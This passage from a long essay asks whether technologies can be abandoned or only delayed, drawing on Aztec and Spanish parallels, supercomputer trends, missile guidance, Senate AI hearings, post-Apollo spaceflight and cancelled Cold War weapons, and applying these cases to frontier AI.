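Drago thinks particular choices mattered far more. Google published its research on the transformer even though secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He says decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer. But he does not estimate what other laboratories would have done if Google and OpenAI had chosen differently, and if Dafoe is right about windows, the delay might have been only a few years.

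### How much isolated societies had in common

The comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards relies on broad categories. "Currency" covers both cacao beans and silver coins, and the more loosely we describe a technology, the easier it is to find in more than one society. In 1519 the Spaniards had guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had neither.

Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the comparison to forecast. People in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BC. In Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya, writing appeared only in the first millennium BC, around two thousand years later. If two societies on the same path can be that far apart, convergence is compatible with almost any prediction about AI in this century.

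Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull carts. Drago is unconvinced, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas of South America had llamas, which can pull carts.

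But even though llamas can pull carts, carts were not necessarily worth building, especially on mountain roads with steps, where a llama can carry the load on its back. If wheels were of little use locally, their absence fits the determinist view that people adopt what works. Drago's other examples include Roman concrete and a geared machine that ancient Greeks used to track the heavens. They show that societies can lose a technology for more than a thousand years, which is evidence against steady progress. They are weaker evidence about choice, because there is no sign that anyone decided to give these technologies up.

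Drago's more serious charge is that nothing could prove the thesis wrong. When a society lacks a technology, a determinist can always answer that it will come later. Wheels are now common in Mexico City, for instance, but they spread there from Europe, so they are no evidence that Mesoamericans would have adopted them unaided. And when people hold a technology back, Barnett and colleagues can answer that it offered no quick and overwhelming advantage. The charge is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues could make the thesis testable by naming the technologies that offer such an advantage and saying when each should exist. They name one, AI that can do virtually all human jobs, but give no date for it.

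A different objection is that small differences, such as one person's decision in a rare event, should accumulate until technological histories diverge. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed.

That conclusion does not follow. Petrov's decision shows that a catastrophe could have interrupted technological progress, and Chalmers's forecast already allows for such interruptions as defeaters. It gives no reason to think that the survivors would later have invented different things. Even large differences can also fade. Dafoe notes that the German and Japanese economies recovered from the Second World War in less than a decade and then returned to their earlier growth paths.

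The same invention can affect societies differently. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of different characters, while a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. Movable type changed Europe much more than it changed China. Even if determinists are right that inventions recur, they may be wrong about the effects.

### Why trajectories last

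Some economists have proposed a more modest kind of fixed path. They call a sustained direction of improvement, such as denser chips or faster computers, a technological trajectory. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described such trajectories as "natural". Engineers who have built a successful aircraft usually begin the next one by varying a few features and fixing the first one's problems. Giovanni Dosi wrote that a path, once established, has "a momentum of its own".

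The sociologist MacKenzie (1996) objects in *Knowing Machines* that "natural" has two meanings. It can mean that people take the next step as a matter of course, or that nature brings the step about, as gravity carries a thrown stone. MacKenzie accepts the first meaning and rejects the second. He argues that trajectories last partly because engineers, investors and customers expect them to last and act accordingly.

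Such a trajectory is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that helps make itself true. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote in support of determinism, coined the phrase. The classic example is a bank that fails because its depositors believe, at first without good reason, that it will soon fail.

Supercomputers show how this can work in engineering. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly the machines would get faster, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of one of them, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he used the expected rate of progress to set his target, which was to make the machine ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert on microchips told him that new chips would provide a factor of about four, so he made several processors work at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

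The same expectation also kept designers from simply building the fastest machine they could. A faster machine carried a greater risk of failure and a higher price, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. Designers and their managers used the expected rate to judge how much ambition was reasonable.

Even people who dislike a trend may contribute to it. A manager who would rather avoid the cost and disruption of new machinery may still buy it because they expect competitors to. Early success can also sustain a trend, because as more people adopt a technology, engineers gain experience with it and companies spend more on improving it, until it becomes better than its neglected rivals.

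MacKenzie does not claim that belief is enough to keep a trend going. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, and they were wrong. His evidence on supercomputers is incomplete because he had not yet been able to interview the Japanese designers or Seymour Cray, the most famous designer in the field. But if he is even partly right, a long trend is weaker evidence of a fixed path than it seems. It may show only that confidence has held so far, and investors can lose confidence well before engineers reach a physical limit.

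### Who wanted accurate missiles?

MacKenzie's most detailed case is the guidance of nuclear missiles. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993) describes the politics and pressures that shaped it through a succession of weapons.

A missile with inertial guidance steers without outside signals. Gyroscopes detect each twist of a small platform inside the missile, and electric motors correct the twist, so the platform keeps its orientation. Other instruments measure the missile's acceleration, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate its speed and position. Small errors build up during the flight, so hitting a target on another continent requires extremely precise gyroscopes.

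Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the method's leading advocate. In 1953 he crossed the United States in a B-29 bomber under inertial guidance. The organisation that grew out of his laboratory, also called Draper, says this was the first demonstration of its kind. His team then worked on ballistic missiles for the Air Force and later for the Navy, including the guidance system of the first Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. According to MacKenzie, he had to both build the instruments and convince the armed forces that they needed them.

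His customers wanted different things. The Air Force wanted to destroy military targets, including missiles in hardened silos, which only a very close hit could disable. The Navy at first presented Polaris mainly as a way to retaliate against cities, which required much less accuracy. It later set out to hit silos as well, with its Trident II missile. By then the laboratories, contractors and military offices that worked on guidance all had an interest in improving it further.

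Missile guidance could have developed differently. Early versions of the Atlas missile received steering commands by radio from the ground, though an enemy might have jammed the signal or destroyed the station. The armed forces could also have settled for enough accuracy to threaten cities, and spent the money on making missiles cheaper or more reliable. Once airlines had inertial equipment accurate enough to take an aircraft across an ocean, they mostly wanted it to be cheaper and more reliable. The physics of gyroscopes was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain why the armed forces kept demanding more accuracy and the airlines stopped.

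Some people thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a government to destroy its opponent's weapons in a first strike. MacKenzie reports that many of these critics felt unable to oppose the trend toward greater accuracy because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms-control agreement could stop it. He considers their silence one of the reasons missiles kept getting more accurate.

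It is unclear how much they could have achieved by speaking up. The Soviet Union was improving its missiles too, and supporters of greater accuracy could have cited this as a reason not to limit it. Airlines faced no such rival. The contrast between civil and military equipment is therefore good evidence that users set the direction of the technology, but weaker evidence that the superpowers were free to choose a different direction.

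### Competition as a selector

Rivalry of this kind is central to Dafoe's view, which draws on both sides. He noticed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find people making real choices, while scholars who look at centuries find patterns that nobody chose. He thinks both can be right. Someone who studies how wind ripples water may be right about the ripples and still overlook the Moon's effect on the tides.

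Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the long-run force. In his words, technology "merely opens the door", and competition "forces us through". When a new technology becomes available, each group is free to ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice was real but could last only until stronger countries decided to end it.

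Dafoe overstates when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms. Feudal lords kept arsenals of old-fashioned guns, and farmers used guns against wild animals. In 1853 Japan lacked modern artillery and steam power. The overstatement only slightly weakens his argument, since Japan had still fallen far behind and had to change course under threat.

The example also shows how slowly competition can work. A prediction in 1650 that Japan would eventually have to adopt the most advanced weapons would have been right, but of no use for two centuries. Japan could wait so long partly because the sea protected it. A country bordering powerful states would have had much less time.

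Competition of this sort also needs a rival that already has the technology. It therefore explains the spread of steamships better than it explains why anyone paid for the first one. Dafoe answers that people anticipate competition. Governments and companies try to imagine what a rival might do and prepare for it, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they do not have to learn from crashes. But they are then acting on a belief about the rival, which may be false, and this brings Dafoe's explanation close to MacKenzie's.

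Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times and that countries share much more culture than they did a century ago. Both changes make his mechanism less reliable. If the main rivals hold back from a technology for the same reasons, none of them can force the others to adopt it.

Still, he is doubtful about deliberate attempts to steer technology. Somebody would have to identify two workable paths and predict the consequences of each, and people are bad at both tasks. He also suspects that historians exaggerate how much early choices matter. Electric cars, for instance, existed a century ago, and he thinks their costs and limitations probably explain their failure better than any missed opportunity.

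Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors worried about climate change supported it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. They foresaw the harm from one path and paid to make another one cheaper. This fits Dafoe's mechanism quite well, because solar and wind power spread most easily once buyers no longer had to give anything up to choose them. But it contradicts the claim by Barnett and colleagues that humanity has no real say in how its technologies develop.

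### Inevitability in the Senate

If expectations help to sustain a technology, lawmakers' beliefs about AI matter. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings (15 hours of recordings) on AI oversight, held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, academics and media executives. Leach picked out short passages, grouped them by theme and wrote notes on the beliefs about AI that the participants seemed to share.

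Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed the beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American AI companies advanced American values. On inevitability, William Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach observes that Altman treated the technology's existence as given and discussed only when and how to release it.

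Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI as impossible even though experts were asking for it.

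The quotations show that this belief was voiced at the hearings, but they are weaker evidence of its origin or effects. Leach coded the passages alone and presents representative examples, without counting how many senators agreed or disagreed. She argues that senators took up the industry's ideas, but Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did not do so until the third. Blumenthal may also have had ordinary political reasons, such as a lack of votes, to doubt that a pause would happen.

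Blumenthal had ruled out a general pause, but in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that Congress require companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. A regulator could then refuse permission to an individual developer.

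## Why did human spaceflight not follow the path expected after Apollo?

Human spaceflight is the best-known example of a technology that advanced less far than expected. People first reached orbit in 1961 and landed on the Moon in 1969, and many engineers and officials expected Mars to come next. But after December 1972, nobody went beyond low Earth orbit, where space stations fly, for more than 53 years.

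### The plan of 1969

Richard Nixon became president six months before the first Moon landing and asked the Space Task Group, a committee led by his vice-president, to recommend what should follow it. The group's report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. It recommended a Mars landing before the end of the century as a long-range goal and left the date to Nixon.

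The plan relied on a few reusable parts. A shuttle would carry people and cargo into orbit. A space station module for 6 to 12 people would circle the Earth, and later versions would orbit the Moon and house the crew on the way to Mars. A rocket stage with a nuclear engine called NERVA, already in development, would travel between Earth orbit and lunar orbit. The committee offered Nixon three versions of this programme and described a cheaper one that it did not want:

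| Option | NASA's yearly spending | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| I | Rising from $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980 | A 50-person base in Earth orbit, a station orbiting the Moon, a base on its surface, and a crew leaving for Mars in the mid-1980s |
| II | $4 billion for two years, $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | A shuttle and space station in 1977, and a crew leaving for Mars in 1986 |
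| III | As option II, without the later peak | As option II, with the date for Mars left open |
| Low level | Falling to $2–3 billion | More robotic missions, but no astronauts once the Apollo hardware ran out |

NASA's own planners were bolder. In June 1969, according to Space Daily, they were aiming for a lunar base by 1976. The space historian John Logsdon (2014) recounts in *Lessons from the Past* that in August they showed the committee a plan for a crew to leave Earth on November 12, 1981 and reach Mars on August 9, 1982. The committee agreed that a 1981 launch looked achievable, but rejected a programme run as fast as technology allowed because it would cost far more than NASA was likely to get.

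So the committee was forecasting what NASA could do if the government paid, and it acknowledged growing public objections to the cost of sending people into space. NASA's spending had already fallen from almost $6 billion a year to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 to 190,000.

### What happened instead

Nixon rejected the plan within six months. His budget forced NASA to cancel two Moon landings in 1970 and to suspend production of the Saturn V, the rocket that had launched the Apollo crews. NASA had built the Saturn V and its launch facilities expecting to use them for many years. The unused rockets became museum exhibits. In 1973 the government also cancelled NERVA, which had no mission without a lunar base or a flight to Mars.

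Nixon tried hard during 1971 to end the Moon landings even sooner by cancelling Apollo 16 and 17, but his advisers talked him out of it, as Logsdon recounts in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014). When the Apollo 17 crew left the Moon in December 1972, Nixon said that this might be "the last time in this century that men will walk on the Moon". No one walked there again that century, an outcome that Nixon's own decisions had made likely.

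The Space Shuttle was the part of the plan that survived. George Low, a senior NASA official, had argued in 1970 that a shuttle would let the United States keep sending people into space without committing itself to a major new goal, which suited Nixon. In October 1971 Alexander Flax, who chaired a panel of presidential science advisers, warned that most of the panel doubted the programme could succeed without a long-term national commitment like the one that had sustained Apollo. Nixon approved the Shuttle anyway in January 1972. Over the next four decades, the Shuttle and later the space station it was meant to serve took up so much of NASA's budget that little remained for sending people farther.

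Official figures show how far NASA's share of federal spending fell. The shares up to 1975 come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The 2025 share is calculated from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Final Monthly Treasury Statement* (2025), which lists $24.6 billion for NASA out of $7.01 trillion in total spending.

| Fiscal year | NASA's share of federal spending | NASA's budget in 2025 dollars |
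|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.4% | $65 billion |
| 1969 | 2.3% | $43 billion |
| 1975 | 1.0% | $23 billion |
| 2025 | 0.35% | $25 billion |

By the end of fiscal 1969, three weeks before the first Moon landing, NASA had already lost almost half its share of federal spending. President Lyndon Johnson had refused to approve any of its plans for after Apollo, and spending fell as development of Apollo's rockets and spacecraft ended. Since 1975, NASA's budget has grown slightly after inflation, but its share has fallen by about two-thirds because the rest of the government has grown much more.

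By 1974 NASA's budget was worth only about $2.2 billion in 1969 dollars. The Space Task Group had thought that crewed flight could not continue at that level, and it was partly right, since no American flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981. But NASA kept its crewed program by giving up distant destinations, and the Shuttle then flew for thirty years.

### Why the money stopped

Apollo had met its political goal. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to beat the Soviet Union, even though polls showed that most Americans opposed spending so much on it. By September 1969 the Space Task Group considered the race won, at least for the time being, and noted that Soviet successes no longer frustrated the public as they once had. Nixon used Apollo 11 to win admiration abroad but saw little to gain from repeating it. By December he was saying that he saw no need to go to the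 Moon six more times.

Apollo also had only one customer, the US government, which formally gave it the highest national priority while it lasted. In March 1970 Nixon announced that space would have to compete for money with other government programmes, and he did not want to be seen as taking money from social programmes to fund it. No other buyer could step in, and the Soviet Union, the only other country that might have sent people to the Moon, gave up its own Moon rocket after four failed launches.

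The next steps after Apollo were either more expensive or less novel. *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the cost of Apollo at $151 billion in 2010 dollars, more than five times that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Going to Mars in the 1980s would have meant roughly doubling NASA's budget. More Moon landings would have been cheaper, but each was less novel than the last and could still kill its crew. The near-disaster of Apollo 13 in April 1970 made President Nixon much more aware of that risk.

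Finally, the flights brought in no revenue. The Space Task Group admitted that it could not put a dollar value on benefits such as national self-esteem. In 1968 the physicist Ralph Lapp argued that if NASA really returned more than it cost, it should be able to support itself as a private company. His argument goes too far, because many people benefit from scientific knowledge without paying for it. But Lapp had identified a real weakness, since a Moon landing earned NASA no money to put toward the next one.

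Logsdon thinks Nixon's decisions mattered greatly and that only a president as committed as Kennedy could reverse their effects. Yet the early fall in NASA's budget suggests that another president might well have cut it too. Logsdon accepts that Nixon may have judged the public's wishes correctly, and The Space Review quotes him saying that the retreat from the Moon "had several parents, not just Richard Nixon".

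The end of the space race was probably the most important cause, since Apollo had been expensive, unprofitable and dependent on one government throughout the 1960s, and Congress had paid for it anyway. Nixon's decision was abandonment but hardly restraint, because he no longer much wanted what he gave up.

### Satellites and cheap launch

Other parts of spaceflight kept growing. By 1969 the United States regularly used satellites for communications, weather forecasting and navigation. The Defense Department also used them for surveillance and mapping, and spent about $2 billion a year on space. Even the Space Task Group's low-level option, which would have ended crewed flight, included more spending on practical uses like these.

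Satellites had customers who wanted the service itself. A broadcaster could use one to reach viewers across an ocean, and a forecaster could use one to see a storm before it hit land. These customers needed a replacement when a satellite wore out.

Launches remained expensive for decades. The Space Task Group had hoped that a reusable shuttle would make trips to orbit as routine as airline flights. Instead, the Shuttle programme cost about $209 billion for 135 flights, or about $1.5 billion each. At a full load of around 27 tonnes, that is more than $50,000 per kilogram. The advertised prices of the Falcon 9, which has a reusable first stage, work out to roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per kilogram.

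The comparison overstates the Falcon 9's cost advantage, because the Shuttle figure includes development and the cost of carrying a crew, but the difference is still large. SpaceX, which makes the Falcon 9, could spread its costs over many flights because satellite operators, NASA and the armed forces all bought launches, and because it needed many more for Starlink, its own satellite internet service. In 2024 it launched more than 130 Falcon rockets, about as many flights as the Shuttle made in thirty years.

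Communications satellites and reusable rockets have survived with many paying users, but a technology can also survive with a single sponsor. Reconnaissance satellites depended on the government, as Apollo did, and the military kept buying them because it needed new pictures every year. The US military also paid for GPS, which billions of people now use free of charge. Even crewed flight in low Earth orbit lasted for decades with governments paying nearly all the bills.

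Whether a technology continues seems to depend most on whether the need for it recurs. A government can be first to the Moon only once, but it has to keep checking where its rival's missiles are. Having many customers also helps, because the technology can survive when one of them loses interest.

### Abandoned or only delayed?

On April 1, 2026, NASA launched Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon (Lada, 2026, *When will NASA launch Artemis III*). They were the first people to travel that far since Apollo 17, though nobody has landed on the Moon again.

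The next flight, Artemis III, was supposed to land on the Moon. In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, changed it into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. According to NASA (2026), which updated its plans on October 23, the Artemis III crew will practise docking in 2027 with test versions of two lunar landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos. Artemis IV is then to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028, using whichever lander is ready.

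That date may slip. When SpaceX won its contract in 2021, its lander was targeted for 2024. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) reported in May that both landers would need to take on very cold fuel in space, which nobody had yet demonstrated, and that the new spacesuits could also delay the landing. Geo.tv's *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt NASA will meet the 2028 date and that China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030.

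Geopolitical rivalry has returned along with the flights. Discover Magazine's *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that NASA must move faster because of "credible competition from our greatest geopolitical adversary". This time, NASA hopes to have a long-term human presence on the Moon by the mid-2030s, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026). NASA also plans to launch a spacecraft powered by a nuclear reactor in 2028, more than half a century after NERVA ended.

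The government has not gone back to funding space as it did in the 1960s. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's total budget from $24.4 billion in 2026 to $18.8 billion in 2027. The request gives priority to exploration, which includes the Artemis Moon program. Exploration spending would rise from $7.8 billion to $8.5 billion, while science would lose almost half its money. According to The Planetary Society's *FY 2027 NASA Historical Budget with Proposed Cut Context*, the total would be NASA's smallest since 1961 after adjusting for inflation. Congress had refused a nearly identical cut the year before.

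The United States abandoned Moon flights in the 1970s. It stopped making the rocket and chose a successor that could not leave Earth orbit. This was abandonment despite the later return, since serious effort on a technology can end and then begin again. The goal of putting people on the Moon was delayed, by 56 years if Artemis IV lands on time. The goal of sending people to Mars will also have been delayed if people eventually go, but option I's date for the first expedition passed about forty years ago.

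The distinction would have made little practical difference to a forecaster in 1972. Most of the engineers who built Apollo had retired or died before anyone flew to the Moon again. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that people can delay a valuable technology but not prevent it, the delay can last longer than a career.

### Is frontier AI more like Apollo or more like satellites?

AI has many more sponsors than Apollo had. Several companies in the United States and China build frontier models, funded by many investors and, in some cases, by older businesses such as advertising. No single official can end the work by rejecting one agency's plan, as Nixon did with NASA's. The companies sell each model while they develop the next, whereas NASA had nothing comparable to sell between Moon landings, though this income does not always cover the companies' costs.

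The role of rivalry in Apollo is less reassuring for anyone who expects AI progress to continue. The United States funded Apollo to compete with the Soviet Union, and it lost its main reason to go on once its leaders stopped feeling threatened. This happened even though the Space Task Group saw no sign in 1969 that the Soviet Union was retreating from space.

An AI race has no obvious equivalent of the Moon landing, because a country that falls behind one year can catch up the next, and armies and companies can use whatever their side builds. Some people, though, talk about reaching AGI first as if it were a finishing line. If a government believed it had won, or that its rival had stopped trying, it would have less reason to support further work, although companies with paying customers might carry on.

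The closest parallel to Apollo is the development of ever more expensive frontier models, while everyday use of existing models is more like the use of satellites. In 1969 spaceflight was already useful to broadcasters, weather forecasters, navigators and armies. That usefulness did not keep the Saturn V in production, because smaller rockets could launch ordinary satellites. Frontier development could likewise lose its funding while existing models stayed in use.

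Frontier AI differs from Apollo, however, because developers can usually sell a better model to the customers they already have, and what they learn from building it also helps them make cheaper models. Weather forecasters, by contrast, gained little when another crew walked on the Moon. For now, this makes frontier AI more like satellites than like Apollo. It would become more like Apollo if each new model cost much more than the last while most customers found the older ones good enough.

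### Apollo as a deliberate push

Drago uses Apollo to make the opposite point, that societies can steer technology, and it is his most famous example. The technology for a Moon landing did not exist in 1961, and no market would have paid for it. The government did, and in his view it obtained some technologies decades before they would otherwise have appeared. He says Barnett and colleagues dismiss the example because they consider Apollo useless. He replies that it had great strategic value at the time and gave the makers of integrated circuits, the forerunners of today's chips, a stable early market. He also credits it with an early market for renewable energy and with some of the technology that SpaceX later built on.

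Apollo shows that a government can push a technology ahead of its market, but it is much harder to establish how many years the programme saved. For example, the Air Force was also an early buyer of integrated circuits and bought large numbers of them for the guidance system of its Minuteman missile. The chip industry would therefore have had a major government customer even without Apollo.

Drago's use of Apollo is compatible with Apollo's later decline. A sponsor can speed up a technology for as long as it keeps paying, but what happens afterwards depends on whether anyone else wants the result. No one else bought trips to the Moon, but integrated circuits soon had other buyers, and their makers kept improving them after Apollo ended.

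Drago counts the early funding of AI as another deliberate push, and says that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Its success brought AI developers the paying customers that NASA never found for its Moon flights. Those customers now pay for part of the work on the next models, but investors still have to supply much of the money in advance, and they can change their minds as Nixon did.

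## Why were some powerful weapons never built?

Many of the abandoned technologies in Maas's survey on Verfassungsblog are weapons. Giving up a weapon should be harder than giving up Moon landings, because an enemy may build it instead. But Maas argues that governments have held back more often than we would expect from their self-interest. He warns that people tend to overlook this restraint because they assume a weapon nobody built must have been unworkable.

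People can just as easily see restraint where there was none. Maas gives each case a line or less, and he credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. But the United States stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in July 1972, after newspapers exposed the operation, and the treaty against such methods did not open for signature until 1977. Five other weapons on his list were also abandoned for reasons that his summary leaves out or gets only partly right.

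### Two nuclear engines

From 1946 the United States tried to build a bomber powered by an onboard nuclear reactor, which could have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, put the cost at about $1.04 billion by June 1961. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear research, each paid about half. In ground tests, they had run jet engines on heat from a reactor, but they had never built a prototype aircraft or flown one on nuclear power.

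Butz (1964), in *Pluto... A New Strategic System or Just Another Test Program?*, reports that the aircraft needed more than 100,000 pounds of shielding to protect its crew from radiation. Poor management made the task harder. The Defense Department kept switching between long-term research and a rush to produce a weapon, and once kept the commission waiting more than two years for a major decision. GAO also found $17 million worth of facilities that the programme had hardly used.

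In March 1961, President Kennedy ended the project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. He told Congress that after nearly fifteen years the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote, and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. He was cutting programmes in which "a very dim promise no longer justifies a very large cost". Some research on reactors and heat-resistant materials continued.

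Maas attributes the cancellation of the American nuclear-powered bomber to cost and concerns about risk. A crash could have scattered radioactive material, but Kennedy did not mention that danger in his message ending the project. In the same message, he cut back the B-70, a fast conventional bomber, because the United States would soon have enough long-range missiles. Those missiles probably also made him less willing to keep funding the nuclear-powered bomber. The Soviet Union dropped its own nuclear-powered aircraft later in the 1960s.

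Project Pluto, unlike the bomber, had a working engine. The project aimed to build an unmanned missile propelled by air heated in a nuclear reactor. The missile would have flown at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet, for at least a day, and dropped dozens of nuclear weapons. In May 1964 its engine ran at full power for five minutes in the Nevada desert. On July 1 the government cancelled the project after seven years and $260 million, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023).

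The successful test helped to end Pluto. According to Butz, who plainly admired the project, the House Appropriations Committee argued that more tests were unnecessary because the engine had proved itself and no branch of the military had asked for a missile to put it in. The Atomic Energy Commission had requested $8 million for the next year, but Congress was prepared to give only $1 million, to put the project into storage. Test flights would have cost another $200 million to $500 million. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed that nothing could stop the missiles the country already had, and he generally considered new strategic weapons wasteful.

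The Nevada National Security Site gives the same main reason, that ballistic missiles could already do the job. It adds that some in the military feared for America's allies, because Pluto would have deafened and irradiated people under its flight path on its way to an enemy. Butz had heard that engineers had reduced the radioactive release enough that it was no hazard to people on the ground. So the danger was disputed at the time, while hardly anyone doubted that ballistic missiles worked.

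Russia has since revived the idea. Work on a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik began after the United States announced in December 2001 that it was leaving a treaty that limited missile defences, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* by TASS, the Russian state news agency. In 2019 an explosion during testing killed five nuclear specialists. In October 2025 Russia's chief of staff reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to Focus' *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"*, a Ukrainian news report. President Putin said in May 2026 that the work was in its final stage. That August both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests arrived at an Arctic airfield, which may have meant another test was near, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another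 test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

American officials dropped Pluto because they were sure that ballistic missiles would reach their targets. Russian officials later became less sure of this and saw the same kind of weapon as worth having. A government that drops a weapon because it has a substitute may therefore return to the weapon if it loses confidence in the substitute, even sixty years later.

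### A giant bomb, radioactive dust and an X-ray laser

In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb to the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Its yield would have been about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Teller's laboratory at Livermore, California, badly needed a success after its first hydrogen bomb test, that April, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, as MacKenzie recounts.

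According to the minutes of the meeting, the proposal shocked one adviser, who said such a bomb would contaminate the earth. Another was willing to endorse Livermore's work on small weapons but worried about how much effort the laboratory was spending on the giant bomb. Nobody ever built it. Few details are public, and the cost of the work is not one of them.

On October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) compares its size to a small school bus. Its yield was about 50 megatons, one two-hundredth of what Teller had proposed, but still too large to be practical. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb a thousand times more powerful reaches only about ten times as far. As missiles became more accurate, armies had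 even less reason to want huge warheads. Both the adviser's horror and the limited military usefulness of such a large bomb counted against Teller's proposal, so we can't tell whether horror alone would have been enough.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested them in the Utah desert from 1949 to 1952 and ended the programme soon afterwards, as budgets tightened. The material was hard to produce in quantity and dangerous to handle, and the army already had nuclear and chemical weapons that seemed more useful. The Soviet Union also lost interest. Iraq tried the idea in 1987 and gave it up after disappointing tests. The two superpowers jointly proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979, but other states never agreed to it, so these programmes ended without a ban.

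Excalibur was Livermore's attempt to build an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that would destroy enemy missiles in flight. Teller promoted it to President Ronald Reagan, whose Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 paid for much of the work. Early underground tests seemed promising, but later analysis showed that the beam was dimmer than the instruments had indicated. The government ended the programme in 1992, after the Cold War, without a working weapon.

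Maas lists Excalibur among the projects the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. Treaties were an obstacle, since one forbids stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. But Reagan's government was willing to reinterpret the treaty on missile defences to allow more testing, which suggests that a working laser would have had a good chance of going ahead despite the legal objections.

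### Cancellation or restraint?

Sorted by reason, the five decisions look like this:

| Reason for stopping | Main reason for ending | Also counted against |
|---|---|---|
| It did not work | Nuclear-powered bomber, Excalibur | Radiological weapons |
| It cost too much | Nuclear-powered bomber | Pluto, radiological weapons |
| Another weapon made it redundant | Pluto, radiological weapons | Nuclear-powered bomber, 10-gigaton bomb |
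| A treaty forbade it | None | Excalibur |
| People thought it unacceptable | Possibly the 10-gigaton bomb | Pluto |

The nuclear-powered bomber and Excalibur were ordinary cancellations rather than restraint in the strict sense, because neither was close to working. Radiological weapons were also ordinary cancellations, because armies had better weapons. Pluto is a mixed case. The United States could probably have built it, and the fear of harming allies was a reason to hold back, but the country already had missiles and so had little need for Pluto. Teller's bomb comes closest to restraint, although nobody knows whether Livermore could have made it work, and no commander had an obvious use for it.

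All five weapons had narrow uses, so these cases support the reply to the historical argument more than the argument itself. They do show that past spending and technical success give a project little protection from cancellation. The bomber's sponsors had spent fifteen years and a billion dollars on it, and Pluto's engineers had met their technical goals.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

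At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Maas estimates that states have considered or begun roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If each programme belonged to a different state and the total includes the nine states that have nuclear weapons today, 22 to 29 programmes were abandoned, or roughly three-quarters. That share depends heavily on the definition of a programme, because a government that only commissioned a study adds as much to it as one that built bombs and dismantled them.

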